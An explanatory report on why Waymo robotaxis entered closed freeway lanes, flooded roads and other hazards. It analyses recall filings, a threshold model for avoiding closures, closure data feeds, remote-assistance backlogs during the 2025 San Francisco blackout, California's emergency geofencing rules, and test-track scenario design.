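The numbers in this example do not come from any real car. C_enter is 100. If the next lane is empty and moving over is easy, C_avoid might be 1, and the car keeps out when p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If the planner rates braking or merging as dangerous, C_avoid might be 50, and the car keeps out only when p exceeds 50/150, or about 33%. A car that estimates a 20% chance of a closure therefore stays out in the first case and enters in the second, even with the same sensors and the same cones in view.

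The ratio C_enter/C_avoid also gives the number of needless manoeuvres the planner will make to prevent one incursion, which is 100 in the first case and 2 in the second. Keeping a car away from a road crew is worth a hundred gentle lane changes, but a hundred emergency stops on a freeway might do more harm than the incursion, so a high threshold isn't always a mistake.

The formula assumes that avoiding a closed lane carries no risk, but merging into heavy traffic is just as risky when the lane is closed as when it is open. A planner that counts this risk in both cases will avoid the lane only when p > C_avoid/C_enter, which makes the two thresholds 1% and 50%. If the planner rates the merge as worse than the incursion, the car will enter the lane even when the planner is certain it is closed.

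As the car approaches, p rises because more cones come into view, but C_avoid also rises because there is less room for a gentle manoeuvre. The table uses the first formula, with C_enter still at 100.

| Distance to the cones | Time left at 65 mph | p | C_avoid | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 13.8 s | 0.5% | 1 | 1% |
| 200 m | 6.9 s | 5% | 10 | 9% |
| 100 m | 3.4 s | 30% | 50 | 33% |
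| 50 m | 1.7 s | 60% | 200 | 67% |

This car's estimate p that the lane is closed rises steadily, but the car never moves over because the threshold also rises and stays just above p. Slowing down early prevents this. If slowing at 400 m kept C_avoid at 10 when the car was 100 m away, the threshold there would be 9% instead of 33%, and a car with p at 30% would move over. A planner that compares paths only for the next few seconds may miss this option, because slowing is penalized now and helps only later, but a developer can add a rule to slow early.

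### The causes in Waymo's recall filings

Recall filings have a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it empty in its flood recall and the June freeway recall, and entered "NR" (not reported) in the earlier recalls below. The company's disclosures about causes come from its short descriptions of the defects.

**The telephone pole.** On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

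- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car steer away.

This is the clearest published case of a car that detected an object and gave it too little weight. Waymo did not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of the harm a collision with the object would cause. If so, p was high and C_enter was far too low. The remedy included new software and a map with a hard edge beside such poles, so the car no longer depended on the score alone.

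Some cars may have avoided hitting poles only because a wall or a bin stood next to them. Similarly, a car that stays out of closed lanes because they usually contain lorries will seem to handle closures correctly until it reaches an empty closed lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how the software either detected the object or responded to it. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then reported nine more, none of which injured anyone. A chain closes a driveway much as tape closes a street, so these collisions resemble the incursions into construction zones.

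Waymo's wording allows for the possibility that some cars detected the barrier and hit it anyway, but press coverage left this out. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reported that the software "sometimes failed to detect" such objects, which may be true of some of the sixteen collisions. Waymo wrote that its new software made such collisions significantly less likely, but gave no figure. The last collision on Waymo's list happened on 11 December 2024, during the software's rollout, which ended on 26 December, so that car may still have had the old version.

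A car can also detect an object but misjudge where it will go. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* concerns a Waymo car that hit a pickup being towed backwards in Phoenix in December 2023. Waymo traced the risk to incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. Neither better detection nor a higher penalty for collisions would have fixed the prediction error.

In recall 26E026, Waymo did not explain why its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The recall concerns only higher-speed roads, where stopping abruptly is riskier, so the planner may be weighing that risk against the risk of driving into the water. Faster cars also have less time to judge the water, which could also explain the behavior.

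A planner can give slowing the best score even when slowing does not solve the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the water is too deep. Stopping carries a penalty of 40 because of the traffic behind. Driving on at full speed carries a penalty of 100 if the water is too deep and none if it is shallow, so the expected penalty is 30. Driving on slowly carries a penalty of 80 if it is too deep and 2 if it is shallow, so the expected penalty is 25.4. The car therefore slows down and drives into the water. A planner would do better if it used slowing to gain time and then decided again before reaching the water.

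Waymo first responded to the flooding problem by tightening weather restrictions and changing its maps, which did not change how the planner weighs a closure against other hazards. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to amend its report with a description of the final remedy. The restrictions do not seem to have been enough, since CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Rivers compares this stopgap with the one in November, when Waymo stopped using freeways while it worked on the closed-lane defect.

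**Closed freeway lanes.** In recall 26E035, Waymo attributed the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. It described only missed signs for the Phoenix incursions, but gave both explanations for the Bay Area. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, summarises the defect without giving either explanation.

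The threshold offers one way to understand the "and/or". If a car put the probability of a closure at 20% but needed 33% to keep out, it would drive in. Better recognition could keep it out by raising the estimate to 33%, and different priorities could do so by lowering the threshold to 20%, so it is partly a matter of choice whether to call recognition or priorities the cause. This is an inference about how such software behaves in general. Waymo has not published the probabilities or penalties its cars use, and its planner may not calculate them separately.

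Waymo also did not name the "other freeway hazards". A car may have swerved between the cones to avoid a particular vehicle, or the planner may have tended to choose empty lanes over crowded ones. Elliot Slade, the passenger whose car entered a construction zone in May, told CBS News that "cars were all over the place" as the lanes merged. Merging is difficult in such traffic, so C_avoid would have been high. But his ride may not have been among the seven incursions in the filing, and he could not know what the software had detected.

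Waymo could probably distinguish between the two explanations by replaying each approach from its own logs with the closure marked correctly by hand. If the planner still chose the closed lane, a recognition failure alone could not explain why the taxi entered it.

### The cost of too much caution

A developer could prevent most incursions by making the car avoid any lane with a cone near it. But the car would then brake hard for stray cones and risk being hit from behind.

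Even justified slowing can end in a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles began to slow at a green light for a police officer directing traffic and was then in a collision with an SUV, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA (2026). The report lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph, which suggests that the SUV ran into a stationary car. It records damage but no injuries. In another report to NHTSA, a car hit the back of a Waymo setting off from a traffic signal on a freeway ramp. Drivers expect to stop at a ramp signal, but they get no warning when a car ahead brakes for a stray cone at 65 mph. Two reports cannot show how often this happens, but they make it reasonable for a planner to count braking as a risk.

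Stopped cars have also blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and Waymo has added features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Those features can create another hazard. According to the school-bus recall filing that NHTSA published, cars drove off too early because the software had determined that they were in the way.

Needless braking mainly endangers the passengers and the people in the cars behind, who all have seat belts and a vehicle around them, whereas an incursion mainly endangers workers on foot, who rely on the closure for protection and may have their backs to traffic. The absence of reported collisions in the freeway incursions is not a good reason to lower C_enter, because the lane may have been empty only by luck.

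The car can avoid much of this conflict if it has options between carrying on and braking hard. With the illustrative costs used earlier, it could ease off when p passes 1%, change lanes at about 9% and brake hard only at 33%. A false alarm would then usually delay the car by a few seconds. This works only if p starts to rise while there is still time for a gentle response.

### After the car has entered

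If a planner penalises only crossing the cones, that penalty won't slow a car that is already inside the closure with an empty lane ahead. It could also keep the car there, because leaving might mean crossing the cones again. A better design would add a penalty for every second inside the closure and make it larger at higher speeds.

**Slowing down** should come first, because it is useful whatever the car does next. Going from 65 to 25 mph cuts the stopping distance from about 99 m to 18 m, under the same braking assumptions as before, and removes about 85% of the car's kinetic energy. The usual objection to braking is also weaker here, since ordinary traffic should not be following in a closed lane. (Other taxis might be, if they have made the same mistake.)

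Stopping protects workers further ahead, but the best place to stop depends on the site. A car that stops beside the cones is close to fast traffic, and one that stops on the crew's access route may be in the path of a reversing lorry. But a car that cannot find a clear way past people or machines should stop well short of them. It should also keep its passengers informed, because getting out beside a freeway is dangerous.

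A driverless taxi that leaves a closure in a hurry can create a second hazard. A car that re-enters a 65 mph lane at 25 mph is 40 mph slower than the traffic, and a vehicle 100 m behind will reach it in under six seconds if neither changes speed. Speeding up inside the closure to match the traffic would mean driving fast near the workers. It is safer to continue slowly to an exit or an opening that the crew uses, provided the way is clear, or to wait for someone to make a gap.

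In some emergencies, local officials in California can declare a temporary "do not enter" zone, and rules the California DMV announced in 2026 require driverless cars already inside to exit. That requirement makes sense for clearing a fire scene, but it would be a poor general rule for freeway construction zones, where the quickest way out may lead past the crew or into fast traffic.

Asking for help also works better once the car has slowed, because at 25 mph it travels only about 11 m during each second of waiting.

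The June remedy dealt with some of this. According to the July filing that NHTSA published, the car now slows when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the software seems to respond before detection is certain. Waymo also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles and gave remote staff more ways to help. It did not specify how much the car slows, how much evidence it needs before slowing, or when it should stop or leave.

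The rest of the remedy fits the threshold fairly well, since better recognition should raise p at a real closure, and giving construction zones more priority over other hazards should lower the probability at which the car keeps out. Eleven more incursions in October and November show that these changes were not enough at some closures. According to The Straits Times, Waymo said the remaining defect is that a car may enter a closed freeway lane and "continue driving". The phrase in the June filing was "at speed", so the new wording could mean that cars now slow down after entering, or it could be a looser summary of the same behaviour. Waymo has not published speeds that would show which is right.

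## Closure maps, fleet restrictions and remote assistance

A car that relies only on its own sensors has a few seconds to work out that the lane ahead is closed. With a record of the closure, it can plan a route around the lane before the trip starts, which adds a few minutes to the trip but avoids the need to brake. Operators can also warn, restrict or advise their cars remotely.

| Defence | Input | Output | Delay | Typical failure |
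|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure feed | Road agency's schedule or crew's report | A road or lane to avoid | Minutes to a day | The crew moves the closure and nobody updates the record |
| Fleet report | One car's detection, or a complaint | A block on that stretch for other cars | Minutes | The first car does not recognise the closure |
| Service restriction | Forecast, incident or official order | Cars stay off certain roads, or all roads | Minutes to hours | The restriction comes after cars are in trouble |
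| Remote assistance | The car's question and video | An answer or suggested path | Seconds, but far longer in a queue | The car does not ask, or staff answer wrongly |
| Emergency geofence | Message from police, firefighters or dispatchers | An order to the fleet to leave or avoid an area | Up to two minutes after the message | Nobody sends the message |

### What a closure record contains

Many US road agencies publish their closures in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). The US Department of Transportation started it so that mapping companies and carmakers would not need different software for every state. Scott Moura of UC Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies told ABC7 Los Angeles that agencies working on highways are "actively feeding data into these data exchanges that connect to vehicles".

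A feed is a text file at a fixed web address, with one record for each affected stretch of road. An invented record for an overnight job might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Road and direction | US 101, northbound |
| Position | A line of map coordinates, start not verified |
| Time | 9 p.m. to 5 a.m., start not verified |
| Effect on traffic | Some lanes closed |
| Lanes | Right lane closed, three others open |
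| Workers present | Not given |
| Last update | 2 p.m. |

The fields for listing lanes and reporting workers are optional, so a valid record may show only that some lanes are closed. A taxi can use that record to decide to slow down or take another road, but not to choose the correct lane.

The "not verified" entries matter because most records begin as plans. Someone who fills in the form at 2 p.m. is describing what a crew intends to do at 9 p.m. The accuracy of feeds varies between agencies, and the only way to measure it is to compare a feed's records with observed closures. Taxi companies can do this easily because their cars pass many of the same roads every night.

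Even a small position error in a closure record can keep it from slowing a car for the actual closure. If the record places the first cone half a mile too early, a car at 65 mph reaches the listed position 28 seconds before the real one. Software that slowed for the record, detected no cones and returned to full speed would reach the closure at 65 mph.

### Why cars can still miss a planned closure

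Planned lane closures change when rain cancels paving, an earlier job overruns, or a contractor swaps two nights. State lane-closure systems track these changes through reports from crews. Caltrans, California's highway department, expects crews to report by code when a closure has gone up, come down or been called off. If a crew reports ten minutes after placing the first cone, the agency publishes every five minutes, the taxi company checks every five minutes, and its cars receive the change two minutes later, the warning can be up to 22 minutes late. Some arrow boards carry a transmitter that reports their position when a worker switches them on, which removes most of the crew's part of the delay.

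City streets are harder to cover. A city may issue the permits itself, a water company may dig with little notice, and the state's feed may not receive records from either.

A correct closure record also has to reach the right part of the software. When a ramp is closed, as some were in Phoenix in April 2026, the routing software can pick another ramp, and the car doesn't need to read a sign. When one of a freeway's four lanes is closed, the car usually doesn't need a detour, but the planner has to receive the closed lane's location and a lower speed. Routing software that treats the closure as a source of delay, as an ordinary navigation app does, may keep the car on the same freeway without sending the planner any of this information.

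California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, requires companies to certify that they have processes for continually updating their maps as roads change. As part of those processes, companies must consider reliable public information "when appropriate", but they are not explicitly required to use closure feeds. Waymo improved its identification of planned construction zones as part of its June remedy, according to the filing published by NHTSA, but the filing does not name the data source. It is unclear whether the closures that Waymo's cars entered in October and November appeared in any feed.

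Relying on a good closure feed could make a car worse at handling the closures that the feed misses. Suppose that one stretch of road in 1,000 has a closure and that the feed lists 90% of closures. The probability of a closure on a stretch with no record then falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. A planner that started from this lower figure would need evidence from the cones about ten times as strong before it kept out. A developer can avoid this by letting a record raise the estimated probability without letting the lack of one lower it.

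### What outage maps show

Electric utilities publish maps of power cuts, usually with the affected area, number of customers, cause if known and estimated repair time. They build these maps largely from customers' calls and meters that stop reporting. The map shows where the power is off, which may be a long way from the damage. The substation fire in San Francisco in December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), almost none of which had a fallen wire outside.

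A live wire can also lie in a street where the houses still have power. The Clay Street wire belonged to the city's trolleybus system, so a power company's map would probably not have shown it. A fire department's list of calls about fallen wires would be more useful to a taxi, but only after someone had reported the wire.

Outage maps are more useful for explaining why traffic signals are dark. A car that has data on a citywide power cut has less need to stop and request remote assistance at each dark signal, which mattered a good deal in the blackout.

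### How one car's report reaches the others

When one car finds a closure, it can send the location to the operator. Staff or software then confirm the report and tell other cars to avoid the stretch. If taxis reach the closure at a rate of λ per hour and this process takes T hours, about

λ·T

more cars arrive before the block takes effect. With a taxi every ten minutes and a half-hour process, that is three cars.

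Three cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November 2026, and earlier clusters involved five and seven cars. Waymo's June filing does not give the times of the seven incursions on 18 May or specify whether they happened at one closure. If seven cars reached one closure evenly over an eight-hour night, they arrived about 69 minutes apart, and a process that took half an hour to keep the rest of the fleet away would have stopped six of them. If they all came within half an hour, the same process would have stopped almost none. An operator can work out which clusters it could have prevented by comparing its own delay with the times of the incursions.

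Fast reporting does not help if the first car drives in without recognising the closure, because it then has nothing to report. Cars with the same software tend to fail at the same places, so the seventh car to arrive may do no better than the first. If each of the seven instead had an independent 50% chance of recognising the closure, the chance that all seven missed it would be less than 1%. The filing lists only the cars that went in, and others may have recognised the same closures and stayed out. In that case, Waymo had the information it needed but did not use it in time.

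Some warnings do not depend on recognising cones. A car could report that it has driven a mile in an empty lane beside slow traffic, or that a patrol car is following it with its lights on. Passengers can also call. Elliot Slade and the highway patrol both knew within moments that his Waymo was in a construction zone, and one call could have led Waymo to block the zone for its whole fleet. Empty cars have no passenger to make that call. Hatlestad (2026), a San Diego climate campaigner, writes in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months were without a passenger.

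The operator also has to decide when to lift a block. If it expires while the cones are still out, the next car may drive in, but without an expiry date a single false report can keep the fleet off a street for months. One solution is to lift the block only after a car in an adjacent open lane has filmed the blocked stretch and a person has checked the video.

### Restrictions by place, time and weather

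A restriction keeps cars off a road whether or not they can recognise the hazard there, so it is the most dependable defence against hazards the software handles badly, provided the operator acts early enough.

On Wednesday 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area. At around 11 a.m., Waymo announced in its app that it had paused service until road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Service had not resumed by 2:30 p.m. One Waymo car temporarily blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole streets. Another was disabled that morning in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

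Some Waymo cars got stuck before the pause began. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a video of one stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it. Another idled in the road and told its rider to stay inside. Engadget reported that the pause covered only San Francisco, while CBS said it covered the whole Bay Area. CBS is probably right, since a post that Engadget reproduced also refers to the Bay Area service.

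Waymo already knew about the hazard from its flood recall and its service pauses in Georgia and Texas in May. Forecasters usually give a day or more of warning for such a storm. But a forecast covers a region, while flooding depends on local conditions such as a blocked drain or a dip at one intersection. An operator that paused for every wet forecast would lose many days of service when nothing flooded. It could disrupt service less by first closing known low spots when heavy rain begins, and pausing fully only in worse conditions.

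A pause also takes time to take full effect because cars are already on the road. Hatlestad puts Waymo's average trip in California at about 3.9 miles, or roughly 16 minutes at an average of 15 mph. After dropping off its passenger, the car still has to drive to a depot or find somewhere to wait. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company told its cars to pull over and park during the December blackout, then brought them back to depots in waves. In a storm, a car that parks at the nearest free kerb may end up in rising water or under a damaged tree, so the operator needs a list of safe places to park beforehand.

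Regulators can also restrict service. California's DMV requires permit applicants to identify conditions in which their cars cannot drive reliably, and its examples include construction zones, fog and wet roads. A company that wants to remove a condition from its permit has to apply again and, for an ordinary taxi, test for at least 25,000 miles in automated mode on public roads. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately reduce the number of cars, limit the roads or hours in which they operate, or require a person in each vehicle.

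The freeway ban of 11 November works even if nobody knows where the closures are. But it shifts trips to city streets, where cars still encounter roadworks and caution tape, although at lower speeds.

### When a car asks for help

Remote assistance normally begins when the car sends a request, so a car that does not recognise a hazard does not send one. Hiring more staff or speeding up communication does not change this.

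California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) now requires operators to "continuously monitor the status" of every driverless car on public roads. Software could probably meet this requirement without a person watching each car, by checking its position, connection and faults. Those checks would show a car speeding through a construction zone as moving, connected and free of faults. Waymo had about one assistant for every 43 cars in February 2026, too few to watch all the video. An operator could direct staff attention better with alerts whenever a car is near a listed closure, or when another car has just stopped there.

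Waymo has said that its remote assistants can view live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its software has detected. If the software has missed a row of cones, the picture misleadingly shows an open lane, and the assistant has to notice the cones in the video. At night or in rain, the cones may be only a few dim pixels.

A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer because the question is too narrow. Suppose a car requests permission to pass a stopped lorry on the right. The assistant sees that the gap is clear and approves, but the lorry hides tape across the street beyond it. A delay of a few seconds can make an answer wrong too, for example if a flagger turns a sign from SLOW to STOP after the assistant has looked. Waymo's cases of mistaken guidance include the minivan that received incorrect guidance beside cones in Chandler in 2021 and the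 car that passed a school bus after an assistant's error.

A remote assistant will catch more of these errors if the car sends the reason for its question and some earlier video along with the current view. The software can also check the assistant's answer against the closure feed before acting on it, but if the software rejects too many answers, the car stays where it is.

The safety of remote assistance therefore depends partly on what the car does while it waits for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while awaiting help fits level 4 of the SAE scale, in which the system needs no human to take over. A car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may be closer to level 3, which relies on a person to respond when the system reaches its limits. At a closure,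 a car should wait before the first cone and out of traffic if it can. If it stops halfway through the taper, even good advice from a remote assistant may come too late to help much.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Remote assistance can be delayed when many cars request it at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sometimes requested confirmation from a person, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment. Waymo reported a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog that delayed some responses. Some cars stopped before an intersection with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle of it, so that drivers had to swerve around them.

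Fast Company later obtained records from city agencies. According to a summary of its investigation by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, a public hearing established that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, though some of the stops may have happened away from those signals. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up a fire crew for several minutes as the crew headed to the burning substation.

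A queue of this kind can grow very suddenly. Let N be the number of cars in the affected area, c the number of staff, h the minutes that staff need for each request, and Z the minutes that a car drives between requests. Once every assistant is busy, they deal with c/h requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every N·h/c minutes. The car spends Z of those minutes driving and the rest stopped, which gives a waiting time of

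R = N·h/c − Z

The table uses invented values of 600 cars and one minute to handle each request. When staff can keep up with the requests, the formula does not apply and the wait is roughly that one minute.

| Situation | Staff | Driving time between requests | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 120 min | about 1 min |
| Blackout | 20 | 5 min | 25 min |
| Blackout with twice the staff | 40 | 5 min | 10 min |
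| Blackout with fewer questions | 20 | 60 min | about 1 min |

In this example, doubling the staff still leaves long waits, but the queue disappears if cars ask for help less often. Waymo's update for regional power cuts should reduce these requests because it lets cars cross dark traffic signals more decisively.

Applying the same approach to closures would be a mistake unless the car had another way to tell whether the road was closed. An outage map gives a car good reason to expect a dark signal, but a half-visible row of cones is ambiguous however busy the remote staff are. If Waymo only raised the threshold for asking them, the queue would get shorter and more cars would drive into closures.

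The formula also doesn't account for how stopped cars block each other. Smith noticed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately can answer the car at the back first, even though it can't move until the cars ahead do. He also considered whether the blackout had cut wireless communications, or whether the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo later reported a backlog, so a queue is the best-supported explanation, but the others could still apply to individual cars. The DMV's rules now require a redundant communications network and a description of what the car does if the link fails.

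Passengers and city staff also had to wait for help from Waymo. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Michele Riva's car stopped before a busy intersection about a minute from his destination. He tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home. One member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold, according to *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws partly on Fast Company's reporting.

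The two summaries differ on the city's 31 calls to Waymo that day. Wilkins writes that they "went unanswered", whereas GSMinfo reports that dispatchers spent nearly three hours on the line. Since Wilkins also mentions hours of call time, Waymo's system probably connected many of the calls and then left the callers on hold. Waiting on hold would delay a dispatcher trying to move a taxi out of an ambulance's way about as much as an unanswered call.

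Outsiders cannot easily check whether waits have improved. Waymo reports stoppages to the California Public Utilities Commission, but Hatlestad writes that the company redacts how long they last and where cars stop away from the kerb.

### Emergency geofencing and access for first responders

A geofence is a boundary on a map that software uses to keep vehicles in or out. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which California's governor signed in September 2024, an emergency official can send a company a geofencing message that identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official sets how long the order lasts and can extend it. California's DMV adopted matching rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists their emergency provisions as in force from 1 July.

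On Clay Street, a message giving the two cross streets could have kept driverless cars away without relying on software to recognise caution tape. The system must be set up in advance. The department first tells each company that it wants to use the system, and the company then has 30 business days to provide the details. In a city with several operators, someone must also send the message to each of them while dealing with the emergency.

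The final law does not seem to cover a lane closure that a crew scheduled weeks ago. It covers only an "emergency", defined as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to prevent harm. A burst water main or a crash inside the construction zone would probably qualify. Earlier accounts of the bill included planned roadworks. In May 2024, Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) described it as a way for local governments to keep driverless vehicles out of construction zones and road closures, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft listed construction zones and planned events as grounds for a message.

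The law also requires companies to answer their emergency telephone lines within 30 seconds and to equip each car with a two-way voice device that connects responders to a remote operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it. These rules would forbid leaving a caller on hold for 53 minutes, but they do not limit how long the company may take to clear the road. Wilkins says San Francisco's calls to Waymo about stopped cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

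The legal commentary site Inside Global Tech notes that federal law may override the requirement for a voice device, because vehicle design is largely regulated at the federal level. That objection is weaker against the two-minute rule, which governs how the company runs its fleet.

Two minutes is short compared with a fire that burns all night, but in a moving closure a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in that time. The law requires only that the company issue its direction within two minutes, so the car may take longer to get out. Before a traffic break like the one on Interstate 280, officers could send a geofencing message if the debris ahead counted as an emergency. Once a car reaches the patrol cars, it has to recognise them and stay behind.

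## Tests that would expose these failures before deployment

A developer can test on public roads for months without learning how its software handles a closed lane with three missing cones, because such closures are rare. A crew can build one on a test track in twenty minutes. It is harder to choose which layouts to build and to decide beforehand what counts as a pass.

### From a list of hazards to a set of tests

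A workable protocol has six steps:

1. List the hazards in the ODD and at its edges, such as closed lanes, closed ramps, police traffic breaks, taped-off streets, pits and fallen wires.
2. Turn each hazard into a scenario, with a fixed road and a few parameters that vary, such as the gap between cones.
3. Choose which combinations of parameter values to test.
4. Freeze the software and write down the pass criteria.
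5. Run the tests in simulation, then on a closed course, then on public roads with a safety driver.
6. Investigate every failure, and after any change to the software, test again with layouts that the developer has not seen.

A hazard that the company excludes from its ODD should stay on the list, because the car still has to recognise it to avoid it. The company should also set the criteria before the first run, because a team that has watched its car enter three closures may otherwise decide that those layouts were unrealistic.

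Crash reports and driving logs are a good start for step 2, but they contain few cases involving fallen wires. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, directs manufacturers to derive scenarios from expert analysis as well as data. It also advises them not to limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already in their databases, so the test should include a wire at windscreen height even if no car in the fleet has encountered one.

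### A lane closure at night

The test road is straight and unlit, with a 65 mph limit, and a taper closes its right lane. The car drives each layout twice. In the first run, it approaches in the closing lane and has to merge or stop. In the second, it starts in the adjacent open lane and has to stay there while the closed lane is empty. The seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones along the lane line, so a test with only the first run could miss their mistake.

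Five factors vary, with four values each:

| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone spacing beyond the taper | 60 ft | 80 ft | 100 ft | 130 ft |
| Neighbouring cones missing | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Old lane markings | Covered | Worn | Fresh | Fresh, plus leftover temporary lines |
| Traffic in the open lane | None | 60 mph | 20 mph | Stationary |
| Lead car in the closing lane | None | Merges early | Merges late | Enters the closure |

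Cones in the taper stand at half the listed spacing, and the same number are missing there as in the straight row.

The first two factors strengthen each other. If n neighbouring cones are missing from a row with spacing s, the gap is

(n + 1)·s

The gap ranges from 60 feet to 520 feet (158 m). A car at 65 mph takes about 5.5 seconds to travel 520 feet. A test that varied one factor at a time would never produce the widest gap.

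Slow traffic makes a planner that penalises delay more likely to choose the empty lane. The lead car tests whether the software gives more weight to other drivers' behaviour than to the cones. A lead car that merges late also hides the taper until the last few seconds, which is a fair test because human drivers often face the same situation.

### How many combinations to test

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 layouts. If a crew needs 20 minutes to set up each one and run the car through it twice, the full set takes 341 hours, or about 43 eight-hour nights.

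Testing every *pair* of values takes far less time. There are 10 ways to pick two factors out of five, and each has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs. A single layout contains 10 of them, so at least 16 layouts are necessary. Sixteen are also enough if the tester arranges them carefully:

| Layout | Spacing | Missing | Old markings | Open-lane traffic | Lead car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
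| 1 | 60 ft | 0 | Covered | None | None |
| 2 | 60 ft | 1 | Worn | 20 mph | Enters |
| 3 | 60 ft | 2 | Fresh | Stationary | Merges early |
| 4 | 60 ft | 3 | Fresh plus temporary | 60 mph | Merges late |
| 5 | 80 ft | 0 | Worn | 60 mph | Merges early |
| 6 | 80 ft | 1 | Covered | Stationary | Merges late |
| 7 | 80 ft | 2 | Fresh plus temporary | 20 mph | None |
| 8 | 80 ft | 3 | Fresh | None | Enters |
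| 9 | 100 ft | 0 | Fresh | 20 mph | Merges late |
| 10 | 100 ft | 1 | Fresh plus temporary | None | Merges early |
| 11 | 100 ft | 2 | Covered | 60 mph | Enters |
| 12 | 100 ft | 3 | Worn | Stationary | None |
| 13 | 130 ft | 0 | Fresh plus temporary | Stationary | Enters |
| 14 | 130 ft | 1 | Fresh | 60 mph | None |
| 15 | 130 ft | 2 | Worn | None | Merges late |
| 16 | 130 ft | 3 | Covered | 20 mph | Merges early |

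Any two columns contain each of their 16 possible pairs of values exactly once. Sixteen layouts picked at random would contain about 64% of the pairs on average. The crew can build all 16 layouts in one night.

This method can miss failures that need three conditions at once, because the 16 layouts contain only 160 of the 640 possible triples. For example, no layout in the table combines fresh markings, stationary traffic and a lead car that enters, though that combination seems a plausible cause of an incursion. A larger set of 64 layouts contains every triple and takes about three nights.

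Pairwise testing comes from ordinary software, where one or two factors trigger most faults. This is less certain for a neural network, whose response can depend on many small cues. A sensible plan is therefore to simulate all 1,024 layouts, then build the 16 on a closed course, along with the layouts that came closest to failure in simulation and reconstructions of real incursions.

### A fallen wire

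In the second scenario, a mock wire hangs across a city street with a 30 mph limit. Some tests also have caution tape 15 m in front of the wire.

| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest point above the road | 0 m | 0.5 m | 1.2 m | 1.9 m |
| Thickness | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| Sag between the supports | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Lighting | Daylight | Dusk | Street lamps | Dark, with emergency lights |
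| Tape | Taut | Sagging | Twisted | Taut, with sandwich boards |

The 1.9 m value puts the wire level with a roof camera, where it hardly moves in the image as the car approaches. Height and sag need separate adjustment because slack lowers a wire quickly. For a span L with a small extra length e, the sag is about

√(3·L·e/8)

With a 30 m span and 1 m of extra wire, the sag is 3.4 m, so a wire attached at 5.5 m would hang about 2.1 m above the road at its lowest point. To change the slack while keeping that lowest point at the same height, the tester has to raise or lower the supports.

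The tester should vary the four wire factors across 16 layouts without tape, then use a second set of 16 to test the different kinds of tape. A car that correctly stops at the tape never gets close enough to test its wire detection, so if a single set of 16 included "no tape" as one of four tape values, only four layouts would test the wire itself.

The mock wire must not be connected to any power supply. It should be real cable, because a painted rope may look like a wire on camera but reflect much less radar. The European Commission's rules likewise require substitute test objects to match the originals in the properties that affect the sensors. The ends should release under a light pull so that the wire doesn't wrap around the car.

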